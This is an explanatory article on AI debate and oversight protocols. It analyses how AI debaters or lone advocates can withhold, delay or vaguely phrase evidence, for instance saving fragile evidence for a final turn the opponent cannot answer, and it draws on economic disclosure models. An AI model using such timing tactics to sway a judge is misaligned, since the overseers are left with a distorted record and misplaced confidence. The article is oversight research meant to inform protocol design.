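# When AI debaters hold back evidence: the timing of disclosure in multi-round oversight protocols

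## Debate protocols, evidence and the choice of when to disclose

In AI safety research, debate is a procedure in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question in front of a judge who knows less than they do. The judge, a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and decides which answer to accept. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a training method in *AI safety via debate*. A debater earns reward when the judge sides with it, so over many debates it learns whatever wins. Their hope that honesty wins rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

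Researchers propose debate protocols because AI systems increasingly produce work, such as long proofs or whole research projects, that the people responsible for them cannot check in full. A person may still be able to settle one disputed step. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes debaters that look for flaws in each other's arguments and narrow their dispute until they reach such a step.

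Because a debate takes several turns, each debater can choose when to disclose evidence, unlike the author of a single written answer. A debater that has found a useful passage in a document can show it at once or hold it back until the opponent has no turn left to reply.

### How a debate runs

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran debates between people, many of them from a university debate team. Each debate concerned a science-fiction story, on average about 28,000 characters long, and a hard comprehension question with two possible answers, one of them right. Only the debaters saw the story, and because it was fiction, general knowledge was of almost no help to the judge.

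1. The judge reads the question and says how probable each answer seems, usually close to 50:50.
2. Each debater defends one of the two answers, assigned at random, and writes an opening statement without seeing the other's.
3. From then on the judge, debater A and debater B take turns. A debater may write 750 characters per turn, of which 250 may be verbatim quotation. The software highlights these quotations, so the judge knows that they are genuine. In one round the two debaters together can show at most about 1.8% of an average story.
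4. On each of its turns the judge gives new probabilities, which the debaters can see, and either stops the debate or pays a small penalty to continue.
5. When the debate stops, each debater scores log₂ *p*, where *p* is the final probability that the judge puts on that debater's answer. Certainty scores 0 and even odds score −1.

Nothing that the judge believed along the way enters the debaters' scores.

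Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used large language models as debaters on the same kind of story. They fixed the length at three rounds, so every debater knew which turn was the last. The debaters wrote simultaneously in each round, seeing only earlier rounds. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared this arrangement with sequential turns, where the second speaker also sees what the first has just said and gets a final turn to which the opponent cannot reply.

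In the original proposal, Irving and colleagues let both agents choose which answer to defend, and the two may even agree. Experimenters assign sides to see what happens when a debater argues for the wrong answer. A more recent design, described in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), also drops the symmetry between the debaters. A solver writes a solution to a mathematics problem, a critic criticises it, and in some runs the solver gets a rebuttal. A weaker model then votes eight times on the finished exchange. The solver's basic reward is the share of votes it receives, and the critic's is the remainder. This reward is used to train the debating model, whereas the two 2024 experiments only prompted existing models to debate.

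### One speaker instead of two

In consultancy, a single advocate argues for one answer, with no opponent, while the judge asks questions. Experimenters call the advocate a "consultant" and economists call it a "sender". Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate. They assigned the advocate the wrong answer half the time and doubled its allowance of text and quotation so that the judge saw as much per round as in a debate. They meant consultancy to represent a worst case of ordinary training on human feedback, in which a person rates a single system's output and may not be able to tell a true answer from one that only sounds true. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also tested an open version, in which the advocate argues for the answer it would have given itself.

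An advocate arguing alone has no opponent to outwait, so any gain from holding back evidence has to come from the judge, either from the questions the judge asks or from how the judge interprets the order of disclosure.

The prover and verifier come from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A powerful prover makes a claim, and a weak verifier accepts or rejects it after challenging the prover. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, adapt this to a person reviewing a language model's answer. In their example, the model's answer is that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser picks one of the schedule's *J* requirements at random and checks it against fixed records. If the schedule contains a conflict, the check exposes it with probability at least 1/*J*. Each passed check adds evidence for the claim,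 and the organiser accepts it once the evidence reaches a threshold set beforehand. The organiser rejects the claim if a check fails or the permitted rounds run out first.

Under these rules, a prover gains little from timing its disclosures. The verifier chooses what to examine next, counts a closing argument only if it passes a check, and rejects a prover that stalls. A debate judge cannot reject by default, because one of the two answers has to win. Any argument or evidence left unanswered at the end counts in full.

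Machine-learning researchers also use the term "prover-verifier game" for a way of training models. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes the aim as to train a prover whose outputs a less capable verifier can reliably check. That work concerns the readability of solutions more than the timing of evidence.

### Lying, withholding, delaying and staying vague

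Suppose the question about a story is whether the captain knew the hull was cracked before launch. Bob must argue that the captain did not know. Bob has found a sentence saying that the engineer's report was still unopened in the captain's desk after launch. He has also found an earlier breakfast scene in which the engineer mentions a noise in the hull.

If Bob writes that the engineer never made a report, he is lying. If he never mentions the breakfast scene, he is withholding it. If he saves the sentence about the unopened report for his final turn, he is delaying. And if he writes that the captain "had no real knowledge of the problem", he is being vague, because those words are consistent with almost any passage his opponent finds.

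Lying, withholding, vagueness and delay call for different remedies, though people confuse them because all four leave the judge worse informed for a time. A judge with access to the text can catch a lie by checking it against the text. Withholding leaves no false statement to check, but an opponent who has read the same story can supply the missing scene. Some protocols counter vagueness with cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent saved at the time of the statement. Delay is the hardest to detect while it is happening, because halfway through a debate it looks exactly like withholding. If the judge stops early, it becomes withholding, whatever the debater intended.

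Published classifications of deception by language models cover three of the four acts. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates fabrication, omission and pragmatic distortion, its term for true statements that mislead by framing or emphasis. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents that report back to a user on errands such as returning a purchase. It uses similar categories: an explicit false claim, omission of a known material fact, and evasive wording about a known problem. Its scoring does take time into account, treating an agent as knowing a result only from the turn after the result appeared and recording whether the agent later corrected a misleading report.

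Neither scheme has a category for delayed disclosure. The closest is an omission that the speaker later corrects. The correction may be enough for a user waiting for a task to be finished, but it often isn't enough in a debate, because the opponent may no longer have a chance to respond once the evidence is disclosed.

### Evidence, argument and who can see what

In the captain's story, the sentence about the unopened report is evidence, and Bob's inference that the captain was ignorant is argument. They differ in what the judge can check. Hard evidence is material that the judge can confirm is real, so a debater can hide it but cannot forge it. Khan and colleagues built this into their software, which marks a quotation as verified only if it matches the text, and they told judges to trust only verified quotations. Irving and colleagues considered some guarantee of this kind essential, because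 debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if the coin is never revealed.

Debaters can mislead a judge with genuine evidence by choosing which parts to reveal. Irving and colleagues first tested debate with a game in which two agents saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, four or six in all. The agents could not lie about a pixel, but they could choose pixels that made a 5 look like a 6.

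Who can see the evidence matters as much as whether it is real, and there are three arrangements to keep apart.

In the first, the judge and the debaters see the same material. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave the judge the same programming or logic problem and the same proposed answer as the debaters. A critic can still point out something the judge missed, such as an input on which the program fails, and could in principle do so late. But the judge might find the fault alone in the meantime.

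In the story experiments, both debaters have the evidence and only the judge lacks it. Because Alice has read the same sentences as Bob, he can surprise her only with his choice of which one to quote, and she can prevent this by raising it first.

The remaining case is evidence that only one debater holds. The mathematical model in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) gives both debaters full knowledge of the facts, but the paper lists as an extension the case where each debater receives its own partial observation of the world. A debater can hardly prepare a reply to evidence it does not know exists. Results from shared stories therefore carry over to private evidence only if this lack of preparation makes no difference, which seems doubtful.

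These set-ups also differ from the problem that motivates them, because they use hidden text as a stand-in for better reasoning. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that they replace "thinks better" with "knows more", because a system that reasons far better than its judge is hard to arrange in a laboratory. A stronger reasoner may instead hold back a line of argument, with no document behind it for the judge to check.

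### The basic case for waiting

In this example, the debate about the captain's story has four rounds, with Alice speaking first in each and Bob second. The judge starts at 0.5 for Bob's answer. The sentence about the unopened report raises this to 0.8 if Alice doesn't answer it, or to 0.6 if she answers with the breakfast scene. The example ignores everything else in the debate.

If Bob shows the sentence in round one, Alice replies in round two and the debate ends at 0.6. Showing it in round two or three gives the same result, because Alice can still reply. Bob gains only by waiting until the final turn, in round four, when Alice cannot reply and the debate ends at 0.8.

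The gain depends on how well the evidence survives a reply. Robust evidence still supports its side after the best reply, while fragile evidence loses its force. Bob's sentence is closer to fragile, because Alice's reply removes two thirds of its effect on the judge. If her reply had left the judge at 0.8, Bob could have shown the sentence at any point.

How much Bob gains by waiting also depends on the reward. Under the logarithmic score of Michael and colleagues, ending at 0.8 instead of 0.6 is worth about 0.42 points to him. If he cares only about winning, and the judge picks the likelier answer, he wins either way and gains nothing by waiting. But waiting can change the verdict when the contest is close. Suppose Alice's own evidence has already lowered the judge's probability for Bob's answer to 0.3, which is odds of 3 to 7. If the judge treats the items as independent, the unanswered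 sentence multiplies those odds by 4 and raises the probability to about 0.63, so Bob wins. The answered sentence multiplies them by 1.5 and raises it only to about 0.39, so he loses.

An honest debater makes the same calculation. If the opponent's best available reply is persuasive but misleading, even an honest debater has a reason to hold back evidence until the opponent has no time to reply.

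The example rests on four assumptions, and most of the subject consists of finding out when they hold:

- Bob knows which turn is the last. He does if the number of rounds is fixed. If the judge can stop at any point, a debater who waits may never get to show the evidence.
- A reply takes a turn, and Alice cannot make it in advance. Simultaneous turns change this less than they seem to. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose them because sequential order can favour the second speaker, but in a simultaneous final round neither side can answer the other, so both have a safe place for fragile evidence.
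- The judge ignores timing. A naive judge takes each item at face value whenever it arrives. A Bayesian judge, one who draws the correct inference from what was said, what was left out and when, would ask why so useful a sentence turned up only when nobody could answer it. Economists have studied an extreme form of this suspicion, called unraveling, in which silence itself comes to count as bad news.
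- Reward comes only at the end. If Bob's score depended on the judge's belief after every round, three rounds at 0.5 would cost him something.

### What the overseer loses

Even if Bob's answer is right and the judge would have accepted it either way, the delay does damage. The breakfast scene never enters the transcript, so the judge does not learn that the captain had any warning, and nobody finds out whether Bob's sentence survives the obvious objection. If that objection is fair, the judge also ends up more confident than the story supports. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) argues more generally that a correct verdict leaves the agents free to choose which true claims to present and in what order, and concludes that overseers should evaluate what the transcript conveys as well as the verdict.

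Training can compound the loss. A debater that is rewarded more for finishing at 0.8 than at 0.6 is pushed towards late disclosure in every such debate, including those where its answer is correct. Irving and colleagues also suggested saving human effort by training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates. If the human judges did not account for timing, that model would learn from them to give untested evidence full weight.

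## Why silence can count against the side that keeps it

Bob could save his sentence about the unopened report because the judge in that example drew no conclusion from what Bob had not yet shown. Economists have studied what happens when the judge does. Their central result, called unraveling, is that a judge who reasons correctly about silence can lead an advocate to disclose everything, even without an opponent or a rule requiring disclosure.

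### The chain of inference

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument in 1981. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, presents it as a meeting between a salesman who knows the facts about a product and a buyer who decides how much of it to buy. The salesman earns a commission, so he wants the buyer to think well of the product whatever it is like. The argument has four premises:

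- Nobody can forge evidence. The salesman may conceal his data or describe them vaguely, but he may not misreport them.
- Showing evidence costs nothing.
- The buyer knows that the salesman has the evidence. Milgrom admits that his model takes this to an extreme, since the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".
- The buyer draws the right inference from whatever is missing.

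Suppose the product has a certificate that grades it from 1 to 5, with every grade equally likely, and the buyer pays according to the grade they expect. If all sellers kept quiet, the buyer would expect the average, 3. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 do better by showing their certificates, so only those with a 1, 2 or 3 stay silent, and the buyer expects a 2 from a silent seller. A seller with a 3 now does better by disclosing too. The remaining silent sellers have a 1 or a 2, which average 1.5, so a seller with a 2 also discloses. In the end, the buyer assumes a silent seller has a 1, and a seller who has a 1 gains nothing by hiding it.

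Milgrom's proof, which he credits to Grossman, reaches the same result without the step-by-step argument. A salesman can always show everything, so in equilibrium, where neither side wants to change its strategy, no salesman does worse than he would by full disclosure. But a buyer who draws correct inferences is right on average, so if some salesmen did better than they would by full disclosure, others would have to do worse, and none do. Every salesman therefore ends up with the estimate he would have got by showing all his data. Buyers can be suspicious of vague reports for the same reason. A buyer who hears that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard may infer that it does not exceed it by much.

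Software that verifies quotations secures the premise about forgery in a story debate. The other premises are much less safe there.

### When the judge cannot tell whether there is anything to show

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers an explanation for why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without affecting future earnings. In the model, a manager may have no information, and a manager who has none cannot prove it. Investors therefore cannot tell whether a silent manager has nothing to disclose or is withholding bad news, which gives managers with bad news a reason to stay silent. Jung and Kwon developed the model further in 1988.

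A small example shows how much an advocate can hide this way. The value of a piece of evidence is the probability that the judge would assign to the advocate's answer after seeing it. With probability *p*, the advocate has a piece of evidence, and its value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the advocate has none, the right estimate is 0.5. The advocate shows the evidence if its value is above a threshold *x* and hides it otherwise.

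A silent advocate is then one of two kinds. With probability 1 − *p* there was no evidence, and the estimate should be ½. With probability *p·x* there was evidence worth less than *x*, and it was worth *x*/2 on average. A Bayesian judge weighs the two together:

estimate after silence = [(1 − *p*)·½ + *p·x·x*/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *p·x*]

At the threshold the advocate does equally well by showing or hiding, so this estimate must equal *x*. Multiplying out gives

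*p·x*²/2 + (1 − *p*)·*x* − (1 − *p*)/2 = 0.

| Chance *p* that the advocate has evidence | Threshold *x* | Share of silences that are innocent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 45% |
| 0.95 | 0.18 | 22% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% |

As *p* approaches 1, the threshold falls to 0 and full unraveling returns, but slowly. Even when the judge is 99% sure that the advocate has evidence, the advocate still hides the worst 9% of it. In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith proves for general distributions that there is exactly one such threshold and that it is always below the average value. An advocate therefore shows average evidence and hides only evidence that is clearly bad for its side.

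The judge also has to know *p*. If the judge thinks *p* is 0.5 when it is 0.8, an advocate can hide everything below 0.41, and the judge will read silence as 0.41 when the correct figure is about 0.32.

In the story debates, the judge knows that both debaters have read the whole text, but not whether the text contains anything on a given point. If Bob quotes nothing about warnings before the launch, the story may not mention any. The model still applies if *p* is the chance that a relevant passage exists and the judge can estimate it reasonably well. It is harder to apply to a system that reasons better than its judge, because the judge has little basis for guessing which arguments the system has found. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) identifies the condition common to this family of models: unraveling fails when the amount of evidence is uncertain and the sender cannot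 prove that it has no more. To check that a debater had quoted everything relevant, the judge would have to read the story, which the debate was meant to avoid.

### When there is more evidence than room to show it

Advocates also withhold some evidence if disclosing it reduces their payoff. In Smith's model, disclosure deducts *c* from an advocate's payoff, so the advocate discloses only when the gain over silence exceeds *c*. If the evidence's value is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1 and the advocate is certain to have evidence, the threshold is 2*c*. With a deduction of 0.1, the advocate therefore withholds any evidence with a value below 0.2.

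Debaters face no penalty for quoting, but the limit on quotation lets them show only a small part of the story. Milgrom also considered this case, in which the buyer can take in only *k* of the salesman's observations. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the *k* most favourable observations, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those shown. The advocate is never silent in this equilibrium, and the judge has to infer from what was selected.

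Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, tested both situations with 414 students. A sender saw the colour of an urn, red or yellow, and some balls drawn from it, each marked A, B, C or D. Red urns held 45% A balls and 10% D balls, and yellow urns the reverse. The sender could show one ball in some sessions and up to three in others. The receiver then estimated the probability that the urn was red, and the sender earned more the higher the estimate.

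When senders could show every ball they had, they showed about two thirds of them (66% with one ball and 63% with three). The theory allowed anything from 78% to 100% with one ball and from 73% to 100% with three, since hiding a D makes no difference to a receiver who assumes the worst. When senders had 10 or 50 balls to choose from, they filled at least 95% of the available places, mostly with high letters.

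Hardly anyone was silent any more, but the theory predicts that communication nearly fails when the sender can show only one of its 50 balls. A yellow urn yields at least one A in 50 draws more than 99% of the time, so the receiver learns very little about the colour from seeing an A. The predicted correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's estimate falls from 0.48 when the sender has one ball to 0.05 when it has 50.

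A debate about a story is more like the sessions with many balls than those with few, though debaters have fewer useful passages to choose from than the story's length suggests, because most have no bearing on the question. To the extent that the comparison holds, requiring debaters to use their full quotation allowance would achieve little. Farina and colleagues conclude the same about mandatory disclosure, because it addresses concealment, which almost disappears when senders can select which evidence to disclose.

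### How sceptical people are of silence

The remaining premise is that the judge draws the right inference. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) found that senders showed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and that many receivers were "insufficiently skeptical" of silence unless they got repeated feedback. The senders' stated beliefs about what receivers would do were accurate on average, so they were withholding information because it worked.

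*Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) built on that experiment. The sender held a secret number from 1 to 5 and could show it or stay silent, and the receiver had to guess it. This setup is almost identical to the certificate example, and a fully sceptical receiver would guess 1 after silence. Actual guesses after silence were close to 3, where the chain of inference begins. Senders disclosed the two lowest numbers only 16.5% of the time.

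In a second version, each sender held two numbers. Farina and Leccese hoped this would make an omission more conspicuous, since a receiver might see one number and notice that the other was missing. Disclosure of the low numbers rose to 33.4%. The senders had expected receivers to be more suspicious, but the receivers did not become more sceptical.

That detail matters for trained debaters. A person in a short experiment may disclose evidence because they wrongly expect silence to arouse suspicion. A model rewarded by actual verdicts over many debates could learn that it doesn't, provided the model stays silent often enough during training to find that silence increases its reward.

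Feedback helps, but it is unclear how much. Farina and Leccese describe earlier experiments in which the failure to unravel tended to disappear as participants learned. In the urn experiment, receivers learned after each of 30 rounds which balls the sender had held and what colour the urn was. They adjusted in the right direction, trusting a given set of balls less when the sender had more to choose from, but over the last 15 rounds they were still too optimistic in every version. A judge in AI oversight will often get less feedback, since nobody may ever find out what a debater left out.

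Some of the shortfall comes from the senders. Farina and Leccese cite an experiment in which people still failed to disclose everything when a computer played the receiver, which rules out a gullible audience as the cause. A minority of senders in the urn experiment departed from the theory in the other direction, declining to show the high letters that would have misled the receiver when the urn was yellow. An overseer cannot count on the same reluctance in a debater trained only to win.

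The receivers whose scepticism these experiments tested were all people. Applying the results to a language model judge assumes that the model neglects omissions in a similar way, and that assumption needs to be tested separately.

### An opponent who has read the same story

If judges are too trusting of silence, an opponent can help by pointing out what the other side left out. A lone advocate for Bob's answer might omit the breakfast scene, as human consultants in the story experiments hid key passages, but in a debate Alice has every reason to quote it.

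*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when competition of this kind brings out all the relevant information. A sophisticated and well-informed judge may not need competition, because unraveling already brings the information out. For an unsophisticated judge, competition is not enough in general, but it can be enough if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the mechanism by saying that full revelation follows if, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known.

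In a two-sided debate, one side gains by revealing more evidence unless the judge already holds the belief that the full story supports. Suppose the judge takes each quotation at face value. If the quotations so far have left the judge more favourable to Bob than the full story warrants, Alice gains by showing the rest. If the judge leans too far towards Alice, Bob gains by showing it.

This argument requires very little of the judge, but the protocol must meet three demanding conditions. Both debaters must have all the evidence, they must have room to show it, and whoever is losing must have a turn left to correct the record. Bob's final turn breaks the last condition because Alice has no turn left to quote the breakfast scene.

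### An opponent with evidence of its own

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) point out in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* that most earlier work on competing senders, including Milgrom and Roberts's, gives them identical information. Their model keeps Dye's uncertainty and gives each sender either a separate piece of evidence or none. Each sender wants to push the judge's belief as far as possible in one direction, and the reward rises in proportion to that belief.

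If a sender loses nothing by showing evidence, adding a rival does not change what it discloses. Whatever the rival shows, the sender does best by making its own contribution look as favourable as it can, just as it would alone. When *p* is 0.5, a sender hides evidence worth less than 0.41, with or without a rival. The judge still benefits from hearing the rival's evidence. But Alice cannot expose a document she has never seen, so her presence puts no extra pressure on Bob to produce it.

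When disclosure has a cost, a sender discloses less if it has a rival, even an opposed one. A sender at the threshold between disclosing and staying silent holds evidence that is more favourable to it than the judge would infer from silence. It expects the rival's message to move the judge, on average, some way towards the truth, so it gains less from disclosing than it would without the rival. Kartik and colleagues show that the judge can end up worse off with two opposed senders than with one. If concealment has a cost instead, such as a penalty when withheld evidence is discovered, the effect reverses and each sender's disclosure encourages the other's.

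These results depend on rewards being proportional to belief. Rewarding debaters by their share of a judge's votes comes closer to this than the logarithmic score does. Under the logarithmic score, the exact independence from the rival may not hold.

A judge who draws no inference from what debaters choose to show creates a different problem, because a debater may then withhold evidence that favours his own answer. In *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026), two opposed owners of evidence face a receiver who averages whatever they show, and what each discloses depends on the verdict their disclosures jointly produce. Suppose Bob has shown an item worth 0.9 and Alice one worth 0.5, for an average of 0.7. Another item worth 0.6 favours Bob's answer, but adding it would lower the average to 0.67, so he withholds it. The paper treats pure averaging as a simplification, since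 experiments suggest that receivers have too little scepticism rather than none.

Laboratory evidence on competition is encouraging but limited. Sheth (2021), in *Disclosure of information under competition*, found that competition between senders increased disclosure and left receivers better off. Penczynski, Koch and Zhang, in *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition*, also found that sellers disclosed more when they competed. In Sheth's experiment, however, each sender had its own private information, and the receiver chose which sender to deal with. Senders were under pressure to disclose because they might lose the receiver, not because an opponent could reveal what they had left out.

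### Favourable evidence and the final round

Competition brings out facts that damage the side hiding them. The sentence about the unopened report helps Bob, so Alice would quote it only to get her answer on record before he uses it. If Bob had overlooked the sentence, she would be giving him evidence he had missed.

Unraveling also does not force Bob to show his evidence early. In Milgrom's game the salesman makes one report and the buyer makes one decision, so the salesman has no later chance to break his silence. In a four-round game with the verdict at the end, Bob does. After round two the judge may well conclude from Bob's silence that he has no good evidence, and lower the probability of his answer. This doesn't hurt Bob if only the final belief counts, because he can produce the sentence in round four and the judge will revise the estimate. Unraveling therefore predicts that favourable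 evidence will appear by the end. It gives Bob no reason to prefer round one to round four, and the prospect of Alice's reply still gives him a reason to wait.

The incentive changes if the receiver's beliefs matter before the end. In Kolb and Zhou's *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026), the sender's payoff is higher at every moment the receiver thinks well of it, so the longer it waits to earn that good opinion, the more payoff it loses.

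A Bayesian judge could also apply the unraveling argument to the timing of evidence. If debaters with robust evidence show it early, evidence that arrives in the final turn is more likely to be fragile, and the judge can discount it. But the judge must know that the debater could have shown it sooner. The judge can fairly assume this about a sentence in a story that Bob had read before the debate began, but has much less reason to assume it about an argument that he may have thought of only in round four. Dye's difficulty applies again here, because a debater who had nothing to show earlier cannot prove it.

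## When a single advocate gains by waiting

In Milgrom's and Dye's models, the sender has only one chance to speak. Later economists let the sender choose when to disclose and found reasons to wait even without an opponent. Outside news may make the evidence unnecessary. The judge may interpret a late disclosure more favorably, or have less time to check it. The judge may also mistake old evidence for new.

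Four models each isolate one of these motives. In all four, the judge is Bayesian and the sender makes no advance commitment, so any gain from waiting must persist even though the judge knows that the sender may be waiting.

### Outside news on the way

*Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2011) models a company manager who may learn something about the company at a random time. As in Dye's model, investors cannot tell whether the manager knows anything. The paper adds a later public announcement that bears on the company's value, such as news about market conditions. The manager's pay follows the share price over time, so the manager earns less while the shares are undervalued.

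The manager can disclose before or after the announcement but can never take a disclosure back. Acharya, summarising the paper, calls this a "real options" problem. The holder of a financial option waits to see how prices move and uses the option only if that is profitable. Someone with undisclosed evidence can likewise wait and disclose it only if that helps them.

Suppose Bob, now a lone advocate, defends the claim that a program is reliable. He has a full test report that would raise the judge's estimate that the claim is true from 0.5 to 0.6. After round three, the judge will also receive the result of an independent spot check. If Bob has already disclosed the report, the spot check won't change the estimate, because the report covers the same cases. If he has disclosed nothing, a good result will raise the estimate from 0.5 to 0.75, and a bad one will lower it to 0.35.

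If Bob shows the report at the start, he gets 0.6 in every round. If he waits, he can stay silent after a good result and keep the 0.75, or show the report after a bad one and get 0.6. If he thinks the two results are equally likely, waiting gives him an average of 0.675 in each round after the check. Compared with showing the report at the start, he loses 0.1 in each round before the check and gains 0.075 in each round after it. If the report were worth 0.8, Bob would lose by holding it back, because 0.8 is higher than the judge's belief would be without it, even after a good check.

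A company may hold back even good evidence when an upcoming public announcement could turn out better than that evidence. Acharya describes a possible "information blackout" just before public news, during which companies volunteer nothing. Companies lose least by waiting then, because the news is so close.

Bad public news can then trigger disclosure at once, while good news slows it. If Bob's report were worth only 0.4, he would hide it as long as silence left the judge's estimate at 0.5. After a bad spot check, silence leaves the estimate at 0.35, so the same report becomes worth showing. Acharya and colleagues use this mechanism to explain why companies' bad announcements bunch together and their good ones do not. The bunching occurs only if companies could disclose before the public news arrived.

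An AI protocol gives a single advocate a reason to wait if the judge can get information during the exchange that doesn't come through the advocate. The obvious example is a tool result, such as the output of a program that the protocol runs after round two. If the advocate runs the tool and can hide the output, the result is just more of the advocate's own evidence. A judge who studies the same material as the advocate may also find a fault without the advocate's help.

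Many existing protocols have no such source. In their mathematics debates, Kenton and colleagues tell the judge that nobody has access to code execution, search or a calculator. In the story debates, the judge can learn more about the story only from the debaters.

### A kinder reading for late evidence

Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2012), in *Not Only What but also When*, found that late disclosure is rewarded more than early disclosure in a model with two periods and two pieces of evidence. A judge might be expected to favor early disclosure, since an advocate who speaks early seems to have less to hide.

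The sender is again a manager, whose payoff is a weighted average of the share price in the two periods. At the start of period one, the manager learns each piece of evidence with probability *p*. At the start of period two, the manager learns each piece still missing with the same probability. In either period, the manager may disclose any piece he or she has learned. The market sees the disclosed piece but not when the manager learned it.

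Suppose the manager has disclosed exactly one piece of evidence by the end. The final price is at least as high if the manager disclosed it in period two as in period one, and higher if the evidence is favourable enough. This holds even though when the manager learns something carries no information about the company.

The difference comes from what the market believes about the other piece. For example, suppose *p* is ½ and the disclosed piece is strong. Given that piece, the value of the other is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose also that a manager with only one piece in period one discloses it if it is worth more than 0.1.

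If the manager disclosed one piece in period one, there is a ¾ chance that the manager has learned the other by the end of period two. A manager who has it and stays silent must have found it worth less than the market's estimate. This is Dye's problem with *p* equal to 0.75, and the estimate is 0.33. In half of the cases where the manager stays silent, the manager never learned the other piece.

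If the manager discloses the strong piece in period two, the manager must have learned it only then, or it would have come out earlier. If the manager already had the other piece in period one, it cannot have been worth more than 0.1, because a manager holding nothing else would have disclosed anything worth more. The market can therefore rule out the cases where the manager learned the other piece in period one and found it worth between 0.1 and the market's estimate. Without those cases pulling it down, the estimate rises to 0.37, and 64% of silences are innocent.

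A manager who said nothing in period one probably had nothing to disclose then, and is less likely to be hiding something now.

A manager who holds one piece of evidence in period one can gain from waiting in two ways. If a much better second piece turns up, the manager can show only that one and withhold the first. If nothing better turns up, the manager can still show the first piece late and benefit from the more favorable interpretation of late disclosure. The drawback of waiting is a lower price in period one. A sender at Dye's threshold gains nothing by disclosing. Here, disclosure in period one has to raise the price immediately by enough to make up for both lost opportunities, so the manager discloses less in period one than if there were no period two. Guttman and colleagues also find that managers disclose sooner when they care more about the first price, for instance because their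 company is about to issue shares.

The result about prices applies to any equilibrium with certain regularity properties. Guttman and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists when values follow a normal distribution and *p* is below 0.95.

An AI advocate has this motive only if it keeps finding evidence during the exchange and the judge cannot see when it found each item. This describes an advocate with a search tool, or one that thinks of new arguments as it goes. Recording when each disclosed item was retrieved would not remove the effect in the example, because the market already infers that the strong piece arrived late. A log of everything the advocate retrieved, including items it never disclosed, would remove the effect, because the judge would then know whether a second piece exists. Such a log would not cover arguments the advocate worked out itself.

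In the story experiments, the advocate has the whole text from the start, which weakens the motive to wait, though an advocate may still notice a passage late. A naive judge does not interpret late disclosure more favorably than early disclosure.

### Less time for checking

In both of these models, the manager's evidence is beyond doubt as soon as it appears. But evidence often takes time to check, which gives an advocate with weak evidence a reason to release it late. *When to Drop a Bombshell* (Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin, 2017) models this case, with political scandals as the main example. A candidate's opponents may obtain damaging material at some point before an election. Unlike the voters, they know whether it is likely to hold up.

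The sender is good (the scandal is real) or bad (the scandal is fake). The sender becomes able to release the material at a random date, and may then release it at any time or never. After release, public scrutiny gradually brings out the truth, and an earlier release leaves more time for it. The sender cares only about what the voters believe on election day.

In equilibrium, good senders release their material at once, because they gain from both the scrutiny and the trust that an early release brings. Bad senders randomise and release later than good ones, so voters give late material less credit, by just enough to leave a bad sender indifferent between releasing early, releasing late and staying silent. If good and bad senders released at the same times, an early release would earn no extra trust, and bad senders would do better to avoid the scrutiny. If only good senders released at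 some date, voters would trust anything released then, and bad senders would copy them. Other equilibria exist in which everyone avoids certain dates because voters would distrust a release then, but a standard refinement in signalling theory excludes them.

In one version of the model, scrutiny exposes a fake scandal at rate *λ* and never damages a real one, so a fake released at time *t* survives until the deadline *T* with probability e^(−*λ*(*T*−*t*)). The table gives exact figures for *T* = 1, *λ* = 2, an even prior, and material that reaches the sender at rate 1.

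| Time of release | Belief that it is real, on release | Chance that a fake survives | Belief at the deadline if it survives | Average final belief for a fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 37% | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| 0.75 | 0.43 | 61% | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 82% | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| never | – | – | – | 0.34 |

Bad senders release nothing before time 0.46, so voters fully trust anything released earlier. By the deadline, 63% of good senders have released their material, compared with 28% of bad senders. The remaining good senders never received any material in time.

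Gratton and colleagues tested the prediction on 15 scandals from the first terms of five US presidents who held office between 1977 and 2008. They classed a scandal as real if later evidence confirmed the damaging conduct, and as fake if those involved were cleared or won a libel case. Most of the fake scandals broke in the last three months before the election, while the real ones were spread over the whole term. With so few cases, the statistical support is uneven. A test of whether fake scandals broke later than real ones gives a p-value of 0.114 for the whole term and 0.003 for the ten scandals in the last 60 weeks.

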